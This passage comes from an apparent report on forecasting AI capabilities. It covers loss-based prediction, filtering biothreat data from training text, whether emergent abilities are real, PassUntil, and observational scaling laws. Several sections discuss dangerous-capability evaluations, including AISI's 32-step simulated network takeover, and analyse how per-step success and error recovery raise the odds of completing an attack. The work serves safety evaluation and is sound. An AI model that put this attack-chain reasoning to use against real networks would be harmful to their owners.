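The two E terms are the lowest losses that the recipe could reach on the general text and on the test, and K and κ are fitted constants. If models trained with a changed recipe still fall on the old curve, the relationship between loss on general text and test loss has not changed.

Changing the model's size, the length of text it could read at once or the settings of the optimiser made almost no difference. Changing the tokenizer made only a small one. More surprisingly, so did replacing a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, with Mamba, which processes text in a quite different way. But changing the training text moved the curve a long way. These four models had each trained on about 8 billion tokens, either from C4 or from FineWeb-Edu, a set of web pages chosen for their educational value:

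| Model | Training text | Average loss on general text | Loss on MMLU answers | Loss on HellaSwag answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 417 million parameters | FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 2.24 | 3.02 |
| Llama, 417 million parameters | C4 | 3.58 | 5.33 | 2.95 |
| Mamba, 421 million parameters | FineWeb-Edu | 3.63 | 2.14 | 3.01 |
| Mamba, 421 million parameters | C4 | 3.61 | 5.04 | 2.94 |

The two Llama models have the same average loss, yet the one trained on educational pages is far better at predicting the answers to exam questions and slightly worse at predicting everyday events. The exact size of the MMLU gap deserves little weight, because when Mayilvahanan and colleagues shrank the FineWeb-Edu Llama to 365 million parameters, its average loss rose by only 0.09 but its MMLU loss rose by 1.28. The smaller pair still shows the same pattern, with MMLU losses of 3.52 and 5.56 at the same average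 loss of 3.67. All these models are tiny by current standards, and a difference in loss on the answers may not produce an equally large difference in accuracy.

Equal loss therefore seems to mean roughly equal ability among models that learned from the same mix of text. Huang and colleagues' result fits this if developers of general-purpose models have mostly used similar mixtures of web pages, books and code, which seems likely. Even so, *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) reports public models with the same validation loss but different scores on MMLU and on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks. Du and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models with equal pretraining loss performed differently after fine-tuning.

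### Removing a dangerous subject

Developers can deliberately leave out training text that might help someone make a biological weapon. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of this on models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 550 billion tokens. The last stage, of 50 billion tokens, included extra scientific and instructional text. One model was trained on the unfiltered text. For the most heavily filtered model, they dropped every document containing at least two terms from a list of about 6,200, such as the names of particular viruses and laboratory techniques. This removed 8.4 per cent of the documents from the main stage and 9.4 per cent from the last. In a milder version, a small classifier rechecked the flagged documents from the last stage and restored about half of them.

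To measure the effect, O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice biology questions that experts wrote as a harmless stand-in for knowledge relevant to weapons. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent on the original set, so they removed questions that other models could get right from the answer options alone. On the remaining questions, the unfiltered model scored 43.0 per cent and the heavily filtered one 35.4 per cent, with 25 per cent expected from guessing. In a harder version, where the model never sees the options side by side, the scores were 36.3 and 24.4 per cent, so the filtered model did no better than chance.

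General ability barely changed. The heavily filtered model averaged 55.5 per cent over four general tests, against 56.1 per cent for the unfiltered one. The mildly filtered model averaged 57.9 per cent, while scoring 34.0 and 26.8 per cent on the two versions of WMDP-Bio.

The missing knowledge was also hard to restore. Filtered models resisted further training on biothreat-related papers for more than ten times as long as models whose knowledge researchers had tried to suppress after pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their longest attempts to restore it, at about 300 million tokens, were small in absolute terms. The filtered models could still answer questions when the prompt contained a passage with the answer, so a user with the right documents could get around some of the protection.

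All these models had the same number of parameters and trained on the same number of tokens, so they used the same amount of training compute. A regulator who knew only their compute could not have told which of them had the knowledge.

Average loss would probably not have helped much either, though this is inferred from the scores rather than measured. Suppose one token in 10,000 of a general test text concerns a hazardous subject, and a model ignorant of the subject has a loss one unit higher on those tokens. Its average loss is then 0.0001 higher. Under the refitted scaling law, cutting the training compute of a model like Chinchilla by about a third of 1 per cent would raise its loss by the same amount. A difference that small could not be distinguished from ordinary variation between training runs.

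The same applies when a developer adds material instead of removing it. A small collection of specialist papers could give a model a narrow skill while barely changing its average loss on general text. The practice problems that raised the smaller Llama 3 model's arithmetic score are a harmless example of a small amount of targeted text having a large effect.

This problem is more serious for some skills than for others. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best on precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, and poorly on general tendencies such as producing toxic text. Much of what a model needs to attack a network is ordinary programming and troubleshooting, which make up a large part of the training text, so average loss may be a better guide to that ability than to virology. WMDP-Bio tests only factual knowledge, not laboratory skill.

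### Loss on the right text

If a general average hides a narrow skill, one remedy is to measure loss on text about that skill. Huang and colleagues' results support this. They compared scores on each group of benchmarks with compression of related text, such as coding tests with code from GitHub. The correlation became much weaker when they deliberately mismatched the two, comparing mathematics scores with compression of web pages and general knowledge scores with compression of code. For MMLU, replacing web pages with textbooks strengthened the correlation from −0.89 to −0.93. On a version of GSM8K that models solve by writing short programs, a blend of code and mathematics papers gave a stronger correlation than either alone.

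*SuperValid* (2026) tested the idea more directly, on public models from different families and of different sizes. Loss on text chosen to represent a domain predicted ability in that domain better than either ordinary validation loss or loss on material tied to a single benchmark. The second comparison suggests that the text should cover a subject broadly. *Capability Salience Vector* instead weights each token in the test text separately, because some tokens are more informative about a skill than others.

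Those results concern general skills. A similar test for biological risk might measure loss on unpublished virology protocols. The harder version of WMDP-Bio, on which the heavily filtered model fell to chance, already comes close because it uses loss to determine the model's answer. For hacking, it is less clear which text to use. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) argues that earlier work treated code too much like ordinary language, although code has strict syntax and its own explicit forms of abstraction.

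Measuring loss like this takes little text. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the correlation between loss and knowledge scores stopped improving once the text reached about 3 million characters. The text has to be new to the model, because a model that has already trained on a document will predict it too well.

Comparing losses between developers takes more care because loss per token depends on the tokenizer. Suppose one model's tokenizer cuts a 100-character sentence into 20 tokens with an average loss of 2.0, for a total of 40. Another model's tokenizer cuts the same sentence into 25 tokens with an average loss of 1.7, for a total of 42.5. The second model has the lower loss per token but is worse at predicting the sentence. Dividing the total by the number of characters or bytes removes this problem, but only if both developers use the same test text. Du and colleagues' threshold of 2.2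 isn't adjusted this way, so it can't be applied to a model with another tokenizer or another mix of training text.

Most finished models are also unsuitable for measuring loss. Huang and colleagues explain that a fine-tuned model has learned to predict replies to requests and no longer predicts arbitrary text in the same way. They therefore used only models straight out of pretraining, which many developers never release. Developers also seldom publish loss figures. To include LLaMA, Du and colleagues had to read its losses off charts in Meta's paper, and they could not do the same for Llama 2 because its paper had no such charts. Outsiders comparing models from many developers usually have to use estimates of training compute instead.

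## Sudden gains in ability: artefact of measurement or real change

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of tasks on which smaller models showed no progress. They called an ability emergent "if it is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". When scores on such a task are plotted against training compute, they stay flat at the level of guessing and then climb steeply. Forecasters who work by extending a curve can't predict the climb until it has started.

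GPT-3 models scored close to zero on three-digit addition until they reached 13 billion parameters, a size that took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP to train. Adding four- or five-digit numbers required the largest model, trained with 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP. On MMLU, models from three families did no better than guessing on average at around 10^22 FLOP, but did much better at 3 to 5 × 10^23. The compute needed varied widely by task. Eight-digit addition with written-out working appeared at about 9 × 10^19 FLOP, while Word in Context, a test of whether a word means the same thing in two sentences, required 2.5 × 10^24, nearly 30,000 times as much.

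Word in Context also shows how easily people can mistake a model's failure for a limit of its design. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance on it when given one worked example, and its developers suspected that the architecture or training objective was the cause. Google later trained PaLM, a model of the same general design, with about eight times as much compute as GPT-3, and it scored above chance.

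### How steady improvement can look like a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many apparent jumps in ability come from how researchers score the answers. It separates two claims implied by the word "emergent", that the change is sharp and that nobody could have predicted it, and shows how a model family that improves smoothly can give both impressions.

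Suppose the loss on each token falls as a power law in the number of parameters N, with positive constants c and a:

loss per token = (N/c)^(−a)

Because loss is −log p, the probability of getting one token right is

p = exp(−(N/c)^(−a))

Now suppose a task counts as solved only if all L tokens of the answer are right (L here is a length, not a loss). If errors on different tokens are independent, then

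success ≈ p^L = exp(−L × (N/c)^(−a))

If a model gets each token of a five-token answer right with independent probability p, raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9 raises its chance of getting the whole answer right from 3 to 17 to 59 per cent. If the researcher instead counts the wrong tokens in the same answers, the average falls in a straight line, from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5.

In the formula, multiplying by L has the same effect as replacing c with c × L^(1/a), so a longer answer moves the whole curve to the right on a logarithmic axis of model size without making it steeper. With a = 0.5, a 32-token answer needs a model about 1,000 times as large as a single-token answer does for the same success rate. Gains on long tasks look sudden largely because most of the model sizes anyone has trained fall on the early part of the curve, where success is possible but very rare. Gaps between model sizes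 make the gains look even more sudden. The GPT-3 family that Schaeffer and his co-authors could test had four sizes, and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next, so any climb between those two would appear as a single jump.

They tested the explanation on that family with two arithmetic tasks, multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. Under exact-match scoring, the models appeared to gain the ability suddenly on answers of four or five digits. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be added, deleted or changed to correct an answer, performance improved smoothly with model size. They also generated more test questions to measure low success rates more accurately. With these, even the smallest model scored above chance by exact match, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers grew longer, as p^L predicts.

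"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests contributed by many researchers. At most five of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics showed any possible emergence. In a separate list of emergent abilities that a researcher had labelled by hand, over 92 per cent appeared under two metrics: exact match, and a multiple-choice grade that gives 1 if the right option has the highest probability and 0 otherwise. For LaMDA, a Google model family, the jumps disappeared when the Brier score, which measures the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the right answer, replaced the multiple-choice grade.

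Schaeffer and his co-authors also set out to produce abrupt gains in image models, where none were known, by changing how they measured performance. They trained small networks to reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as network size increased. When they instead counted only the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. Requiring a network to classify several handwritten characters correctly in a row had the same effect.

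These results show that a metric can create a jump, and they are strong evidence that one did so for GPT-3's arithmetic. The BIG-Bench count is weaker evidence, because the 92 per cent figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often researchers used those two metrics. Schaeffer and colleagues also warn that jumps could turn up by chance, and at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families give some 88,000 combinations in which one could. Schaeffer and colleagues say they are not claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

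Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the argument. They noted that exact-match scoring could hide gradual gains, and on six BIG-Bench tasks they found that loss on the answers fell while the scores were still flat. But they considered this explanation incomplete, because they could not predict from the falling loss at what scale the scores would start to rise.

### A chain of 32 steps

The same arithmetic applies to an attack on a computer network, with steps in place of tokens. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, the model has the same chance of success at each one, the steps are independent, and the attempt ends at the first failure:

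| Success rate per step | Average steps completed | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4.0 | 0.08% |
| 0.90 | 8.7 | 3% |
| 0.95 | 15.3 | 19% |
| 0.98 | 23.3 | 52% |
| 0.99 | 27.2 | 72% |

A tester who only counts completed attacks would learn very little about weaker models. A model with a success rate of 0.90 per step would fail all ten attempts about 70 per cent of the time, and its result would then look the same as that of a model with a rate of 0.80. Counting the steps each model completed would easily distinguish the two.

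The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built a similar test called "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network in which a model must carry out a 32-step attack, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. For scoring, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the steps into nine milestones and counts each one as progress.

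In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first complete attack. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps over ten attempts and never finished. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10.

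Opus 4.6 had no measurable ability on this network when judged by completed attacks alone. But it completed 16 steps, and someone following the step counts would have had reason to expect a complete attack fairly soon. This is the practical reason to give partial credit, whether or not the jump in completions is "real".

Partial credit does not remove the jump in risk, however. If an attacker needs the data at the end of the chain, getting halfway there on average may be worth little. The damage depends on p^32, the chance of a complete attack, whichever metric the tester plots. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, note that in many settings relevant to policy, the quantity people care about may itself be discontinuous. A smooth metric helps with the forecast, but the forecaster still has to convert it into the chance of a complete attack.

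Two features of real attacks change the level of skill at which a model becomes dangerous. First, an attacker can try many networks. If the outcomes are independent, a model with a 3 per cent chance of breaking into each network would have about a 95 per cent chance of breaking into at least one of 100, while a model that succeeds at each step with a probability of 0.80 would have about an 8 per cent chance. The jump remains, but it comes at a much lower level of skill than a success rate of 50 per cent would suggest. Second, an attacker can do some of the work. If the model fails repeatedly at a single step and a person can do that step, the model's partial ability is already dangerous.

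### When steps are not independent

The independence assumption is convenient but probably false. Schaeffer and colleagues concede in a footnote that it does not hold even for tokens, but defend it because the resulting curves resemble the published ones. For an attack, assuming independence can make estimates too high or too low.

The average success rate per step overstates the chance of completing a chain when some steps are harder than others. If 31 steps have a success rate of 0.98 and one has a rate of 0.10, the average is about 0.95. A chain of 32 steps at that average rate would have a 21 per cent chance of completion, but the actual chance is 5 per cent. If a human expert completes the hard step, the chance rises to 53 per cent.

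Success at one step may also be correlated with success at another, because some networks are easier throughout or because the model needs the same skill repeatedly. Suppose the model's success rate per step is 0.99 on half of all networks and 0.91 on the other half. The average rate is again 0.95, but the average chance of a complete attack is 39 per cent instead of 19.

Recovery from mistakes may matter most. If a model succeeds at each step 90 per cent of the time but notices every failure and gets one fresh try, its effective success rate per step rises to 99 per cent, and its chance of finishing rises from 3 per cent to 72 per cent. A model that became modestly better at noticing errors could therefore complete many more attacks without improving at any single hacking technique. Whether it gets a second try depends partly on the target. AISI's network has no active defenders and no penalty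 for setting off alarms, so a model that fails a step loses little except time. On a defended network, one conspicuous mistake could end the attempt, which is closer to the assumption used in the table.

The AISI results allow a rough check. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. If every step is equally hard and attempts end at the first failure, that average implies a success rate of about 97.6 per cent per step and a 46 per cent chance of finishing. The rate per step is not 22 divided by 32, or 69 per cent, which would put the chance of finishing at about 1 in 160,000. Mythos Preview finished 3 attempts in 10. On the same assumptions, Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps implies a 22 per cent chance of finishing, or about two completions in ten, but it had none.

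Ten attempts are too few to reject the simple model. Even if it were true, results this low or lower would occur about a quarter of the time for Mythos Preview and 9 per cent of the time for Opus 4.6. But both AI systems completed fewer attacks than the simple model predicts, as one would expect if the later steps are harder. Attempts that ran out of tokens before the end could have had a similar effect. In either case, predicting completed attacks from the average number of steps would have given too high a figure.

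There is also a mathematical reason to expect the hardest step to dominate. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, consider a task in which success at step i has probability exp(−c_i × N^(−a_i)), the same form as above but with different constants for each step. The chance of completing every step is then

exp(−Σ c_i × N^(−a_i))

When N is small, the steps that improve quickly contribute most to the growth. As those steps approach certainty, the slowest step increasingly determines the total, so growth slows compared with the law for a single step. A chain of steps can therefore explain why success stays invisible for a long time, but not why it would speed up beyond what the single-step law allows. For forecasting, this suggests measuring each step of an attack separately and giving most attention to the one that improves slowest.

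### Jumps that survive a change of metric

Replacing accuracy with a continuous measure doesn't always turn a jump into a slope, so scoring can't be the whole explanation. Du and colleagues still found a turning point in exam performance when they measured the probability of the correct answer. Snell and colleagues found the same on MMLU and CommonsenseQA, using a different set of models. Both tests are multiple choice, so the model doesn't have to get a long string of tokens right, and p^L can explain little of the jump.

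A smooth score can also be hard to predict. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer and colleagues ran five public model families on 12 benchmarks and measured, for each question, how closely the quantity at each stage of calculating a multiple-choice score followed training compute. On ARC Challenge, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 on about 90 per cent of the questions. That share fell to about 40 per cent when they divided the probability of the correct answer by the total for all the listed options, as most scoring methods do. Converting the result to accuracy weakened the relationship further.

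The weakening occurs because a wrong option can overtake the correct answer even while the correct answer gains probability. Such fluctuations don't cancel out over hundreds of questions, because probability moving from one wrong option to another changes the score only when one of them is close to overtaking the correct answer. For a given probability on the correct answer, the probability on the wrong ones varied by orders of magnitude.

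The Brier score also depends on the wrong options, and switching to it did not restore the relationship with compute. The same metric had made LaMDA's jumps disappear in the earlier paper. Smoothing the curve in this way is useful, but a forecaster still may not be able to extend it. The group suggests fitting a separate trend to every option of every question, and leaves open whether such trends would extrapolate. The problem also affects multiple-choice tests of hazardous knowledge, including the WMDP-Bio questions from the filtering experiments.

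### Chance differences between training runs

Most charts of emergence show one model at each size, because training large models many times is too expensive. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) asked what such charts would look like with hundreds of models at each size that differed only in their random seed. The seed is the number that determines a network's initial parameters and the order of its training data.

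In one study, researchers trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds for each model size. At many sizes, the results fell into two groups. Some models had learned a method that worked on longer numbers, others had not, and few were in between. As the models grew, the share of successful runs and the average accuracy rose gradually, but the most common result jumped when the successful group became the larger one. A researcher with one run at each size could therefore see either a smooth curve or a sudden jump, depending on the seeds.

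There was also a real threshold. Models with a single layer never learned to add longer numbers, however wide they were. Highly successful runs appeared abruptly once the networks reached three layers. When the researchers varied width instead, such runs appeared abruptly at two attention heads (the components that relate tokens to one another) per layer. Most runs at those sizes still failed, so the models had to be much larger before a single run was likely to reveal the ability.

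Zhao and colleagues then repeated the analysis with a continuous measure, the largest loss on any token of the answer, and still found the two groups. This is evidence against the view that better metrics would make every jump disappear. It also complicates the original idea of emergence, in which an ability appears at a particular scale, because on their account scale mostly changes the probability that a model learns the ability.

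The researchers could not train full-sized language models hundreds of times, so they took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random values, and continued training on a mixture of news text and MMLU practice questions. They did this 80 times for each proportion of practice questions. When practice questions made up 5 per cent of the data, most of the smaller models scored near zero because they didn't answer in the required format. At 10 per cent, one group of the smaller models stayed near zero and another scored at least 25 per cent, the score expected from guessing. With more than 20 per cent practice questions, all 80 runs scored around 25 per cent or higher. The larger model consistently reached that score with 10 per cent practice questions.

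The two groups differed mainly in whether a model had learned to answer multiple-choice questions at all, so the experiment is better evidence about the format than about knowledge. The training losses are more troubling for a safety tester, because across the 80 runs they formed a single smooth peak, with no trace of the two groups seen in the MMLU results. A developer watching only the loss would not have known which kind of model it had. Models with the same architecture, training mixture and loss can therefore differ in ability, at least near the point where that ability appears.

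Nobody knows whether frontier models vary this much between runs, since no one trains them 80 times. If they do, the right forecast for an ability near its threshold is a probability, such as a 30 per cent chance that the next model will have it, and the developer cannot judge that forecast from a single large run. Training many small models is a partial remedy that takes relatively little compute. If 10 per cent of runs at some size would learn a skill, a developer who trains one model has a 10 per cent chance of seeing it, while one who trains 20 with different seeds has an 88 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

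### Measuring very low success rates

If small models succeed at a task once in 100,000 tries, an ordinary test gives a success rate of zero. Hu and colleagues, based mainly at Tsinghua University, developed a method called PassUntil to measure such low rates. The model keeps generating answers to a question until r of them pass, with r usually set to 1 or 2. If this takes K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K. They stop after about 100,000 attempts if too few answers have passed.

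They trained two series of models, from 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, and measured success rates as low as about 1 in 100,000. On three tasks, the rates fitted the law

success = exp(−cN^(−a))

so that log(−log(success)) is a straight line against log N. One of the tasks, guessing a film from a string of emoji, was a standard example of emergence on BIG-Bench. Measured finely enough, even the smallest models were already making progress on it.

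Hu and colleagues used models of up to 1.5 billion parameters to predict the results of 2.4-billion-parameter ones. Their headline forecast was for HumanEval, the set of programming problems that OpenAI also used for GPT-4. They predicted a success rate of 5.987 per cent, and the model achieved 5.990 per cent. That was the best of four forecasts from their more refined method, which fits each question separately. The HumanEval forecast for their other series was off by about 3 per cent of the true value, and the one for the emoji task by 19 per cent. They also extrapolated only a short way, to a model with 1.6 times as many parameters as the largest in the fit and about 2.6 times the compute, since they trained each model on 20 tokens per parameter.

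Some tasks did not follow the law. Hu and colleagues looked at eight BIG-Bench tasks in which a model must pick up an unnatural pattern from a few examples. On five of them, success accelerated instead of following the law's straight line. On the other three, the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts, so the shape of the curve was unclear. A forecaster who fitted the law to small models on the first five tasks would have underestimated larger models, which is the more dangerous kind of error.

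A chain of steps can't explain this acceleration because, by the argument above, it slows growth. The researchers suggest instead that a network may contain several circuits (groups of components that carry out a particular computation) able to solve the same problem. If one circuit starts weak but improves faster as the network grows, it eventually takes over and the curve steepens. A formula with two circuits fitted the data better than the plain law, but it also had more constants to adjust, and the researchers describe their test as superficial.

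PassUntil has practical limits for dangerous tasks. It works only where random guessing has practically no chance of success, which rules out multiple-choice tests. It also needs a fast and safe way to check each answer. A program can do this for code by running tests, but not for 100,000 laboratory protocols. Long tasks also require too many tokens. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for one attempt on "The Last Ones", so 100,000 attempts at that length would take 10 trillion, about two thirds as many as Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. Testers would have to apply PassUntil to individual steps and combine the results, which would again depend on whether the steps are independent.

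### Bringing an ability forward by fine-tuning

Snell and colleagues at Berkeley tried another way to get a signal from models that still score at chance. They fine-tuned small models on the task itself and found that the ability appeared earlier, in models with a higher pretraining loss. The more examples they used, the earlier it appeared. They measured this shift for several amounts of fine-tuning data and extrapolated back to almost none, which let them estimate when a model would gain the ability without fine-tuning.

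They describe each score with a flat line that bends upwards at a certain loss:

score = A × max(E − loss, 0) + B

B is the score before the ability appears, A is the slope afterwards, and E is the loss at which the line bends. E depends on the number of practice examples D:

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

Here k, α and C are constants estimated from the fine-tuned models. To forecast what a model will do without fine-tuning, they set D to the small number of worked examples in an ordinary prompt. They also calculate an uncertainty range for E, because the data may fit several bending points.

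The experiments used snapshots of OpenLLaMA, a public family of models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, and four tests on which larger models had already shown emergence: MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical. Fine-tuning on subsets of a few hundred examples often gave the most useful data. On all four tests, the loss predicted for the bending point was within 0.1 of the true value, and often much closer. In the best cases, models trained with a quarter of the compute at which emergence occurred were enough to predict it.

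Even an error of 0.1 in loss can correspond to a large difference in compute. Under the refitted scaling law, a model with 3 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens has a loss about 0.33 above the floor, and lowering it by 0.1 would take seven or eight times the compute. This conversion is rough because the law's constants come from different models and text. Still, it suggests that the method's reach of four times the compute applies only to its better predictions.

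Snell and colleagues extrapolated over a fourfold increase in compute, far less than the thousandfold increase that OpenAI reported for part of HumanEval. But OpenAI was predicting performance on problems that its small models could already solve occasionally, while Snell and colleagues started from models that showed no ability in ordinary tests. If compute grows fourfold a year, as Heim and Koessler reported, Snell and colleagues' method would give about a year's warning. That would be enough time to prepare safeguards before the next large model, provided the prediction is right.

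To test for a dangerous skill by fine-tuning, evaluators would have to collect several hundred good examples and train a model on them. If the skill were attacking a network or working with a pathogen, they would need to protect both the examples and the resulting model. The fine-tuned scores would still be useful in themselves, because anyone who obtains a model's parameters can fine-tune it too. If a few hundred examples are enough to bring out a dangerous ability, a model that scores at chance in ordinary tests may already be dangerous when used by someone who has those examples.

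## Comparisons across public models

A developer usually releases only three to five sizes of a model, too few to fit a reliable curve, and few outsiders can afford to train a series of their own. But hundreds of models from many developers are free to download. In an observational study, researchers collect these models instead of training new ones, gather their test scores, estimate their training compute from published parameter and token counts, and fit curves to the results. This costs little, covers a much wider range of compute than any one model family, and fills in the gaps between model sizes.

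Public models differ in much more than scale. A 2024 model with ten times the compute of a 2022 model probably also had better data, a better training method and more training on questions like those in the test. Fitting a curve of test score against compute to both models attributes the effects of all these differences to compute.

### Putting unrelated models on one scale

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) assumes that every model draws on the same few general abilities, and that model families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into those abilities. If so, two models with the same general abilities should do equally well on a new task, regardless of how much compute was used to train each one.

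"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" compares 77 pretrained models that had not been fine-tuned, from 21 families, using their scores on eight standard tests, including MMLU, HellaSwag, GSM8K and HumanEval. It applies principal component analysis, which replaces many correlated measurements with a few weighted sums called components. The first component captures as much of the variation between models as possible, and each later one captures as much as possible of what remains. In this analysis, the first component was roughly a weighted average of all eight tests and accounted for nearly 80 per cent of the variation, and the first three together accounted for about 97 per cent. The second component mostly reflected mathematics and coding, and the third mostly programming.

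The method has three equations. S is the list of a model's three component values, C is its training compute, and σ is the S-shaped curve σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)):

score on standard test i ≈ γ_i · S

S ≈ θ_f × log C + ν_f

score on the target task ≈ σ(β · S + α)

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The first equation treats each standard score as a weighted sum of the components. The second gives each family f its own straight line from compute to ability, with slope θ_f and starting level ν_f. In families with a consistent recipe, this line fitted the first component well (R² above 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit) and the other two less well. The third equation converts ability into a score on the task of interest, using the same α and β for every family.

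Compute doesn't appear in the third equation. To predict a model's score on the target task, Ruan and colleagues need only its scores on the standard tests, which give them S. They use the second equation afterwards, to express the result in units that readers can interpret. Within Meta's Llama 2 family, the quantity P = β · S + α rises along a line P = w × log C + b. Solving that line for C gives any other model's "Llama-2-equivalent FLOP":

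log(equivalent FLOP) = (P − b) / w

This is the compute that a Llama 2 model would have needed to do equally well on the task. For GSM8K with written-out working, for example, the published fit is

ln(Y / (1 − Y)) = 2.04 × log10(C) − 5.53

where Y is the accuracy and C is the equivalent compute in units of 10^21 FLOP. BLOOM, a multilingual model with 176 billion parameters, took about 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP to train. Its standard test scores make it equivalent to a Llama 2 model trained with only 3.7 × 10^22, which gives a predicted accuracy of about 9 per cent. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, took 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP, but its scores convert to about 1.3 × 10^24 and a predicted accuracy of 69 per cent. BLOOM used 17 times as much compute as Phi-2, yet on the common scale Phi-2 is ahead by a factor of more than 30. Part of Phi-2's advantage is probably an accounting effect, because other models generated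 some of its training text and the estimate leaves out the compute they used.

### Predicting stronger models from weaker ones

For their main test, Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves on 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B (8.4 × 10^22 FLOP) and predicted the scores of 30 stronger ones. The targets included four tasks on which earlier researchers had reported emergence: unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit ones. Many of the 47 models had nearly perfect scores on the two arithmetic tasks, so for those tasks the researchers cut the compute limit to a quarter of its original value and dropped GSM8K from the standard tests. The predictions closely matched the stronger models' scores, even when the models in the fit did little better than chance. When the task was writing words in the phonetic alphabet,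 the method predicted that scores would rise but not exactly how.

The fitted curves are smooth but can be very steep. On three-digit subtraction, accuracy rises from 10 to 90 per cent with a 6.3-fold increase in Llama-2-equivalent compute. This would look like a jump in a model family whose sizes are a factor of ten apart. For these tasks, this supports the view that gradual gains looked sudden because the data were sparse.

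In the subtraction formula, ten more points on XWinograd, a multilingual test of what pronouns refer to, raise the predicted log-odds of a correct subtraction by 3.4, while ten more points on MMLU raise them by only 0.2. This is probably because the models in the sample that were good at resolving pronouns happened to be good at subtraction, rather than because pronouns matter so much to subtraction. Such a formula can predict well for similar models and still fail for one with an unusual mix of strengths.

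The result most relevant to safety concerns agents, systems in which a model takes a series of actions to complete a task. Ruan and colleagues used two collections of agent tasks, AgentBench and AgentBoard, and held out the top 10 per cent of models on each, which were GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 on AgentBench and GPT-4 on AgentBoard. The predictions were accurate even though the models used to fit the formulas scored much lower. HumanEval carried a large weight in both formulas. But the test was small, with held-out models from only two developers, and when the researchers held out a fifth of the AgentBench models instead, the predictions were somewhat too low. The test also gives no information about compute, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had disclosed for these models.

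In May 2024 the group published its fitted formulas as registered forecasts. That September it checked them on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B, which used about 450 times as much compute as Llama 2 7B. The forecasts held up well on the emergent tasks and were reasonable on GSM8K, though slightly off when models answered without writing out their working. This is better evidence than a hold-out test, but the group had registered only the formulas. It still needed Llama 3.1 405B's own scores on the standard tests to make a forecast for that model. The check therefore shows that the relationship between tests carried over to a much larger model, but not that anyone could have predicted the model's abilities before Meta trained it.

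### How raw compute compares

Ruan and colleagues repeated most of these predictions with training FLOP in place of the components, and the errors were usually much larger. Raw compute did predict the average score over BBH's many tasks reasonably well, perhaps because averaging removes much of the noise. In July 2024 they added clarifications to the paper stressing that its predictions are based on benchmark scores, not training FLOP.

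The paper is therefore weaker support for compute as a predictor than its title may suggest. Its accurate predictions used some test scores to predict others. Its evidence for compute is the straight-line relationship within each model family, which is much as one would expect from controlled training runs. Even within a family, predicting task scores directly from compute was unreliable. The researchers typically needed at least five models to fit a single family, and for both families they tried, Qwen1.5 and OPT, the extrapolation was accurate on one task but not on the other.

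A comparison by the research institute Epoch AI shows how widely models with similar compute can differ. Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, plotted scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, against training compute. Below 10^24 FLOP, most models did no better than guessing, and some did worse because they misunderstood the answer format. Above that level, scores rose by about 12 points for every tenfold increase in compute. On the hardest problems in MATH the rise was about 17 points, but with much more scatter. Some of the GPQA figures from Epoch AI are:

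| Model | Release | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | June 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 33% |
| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | 8.1 × 10^23 | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 51% |

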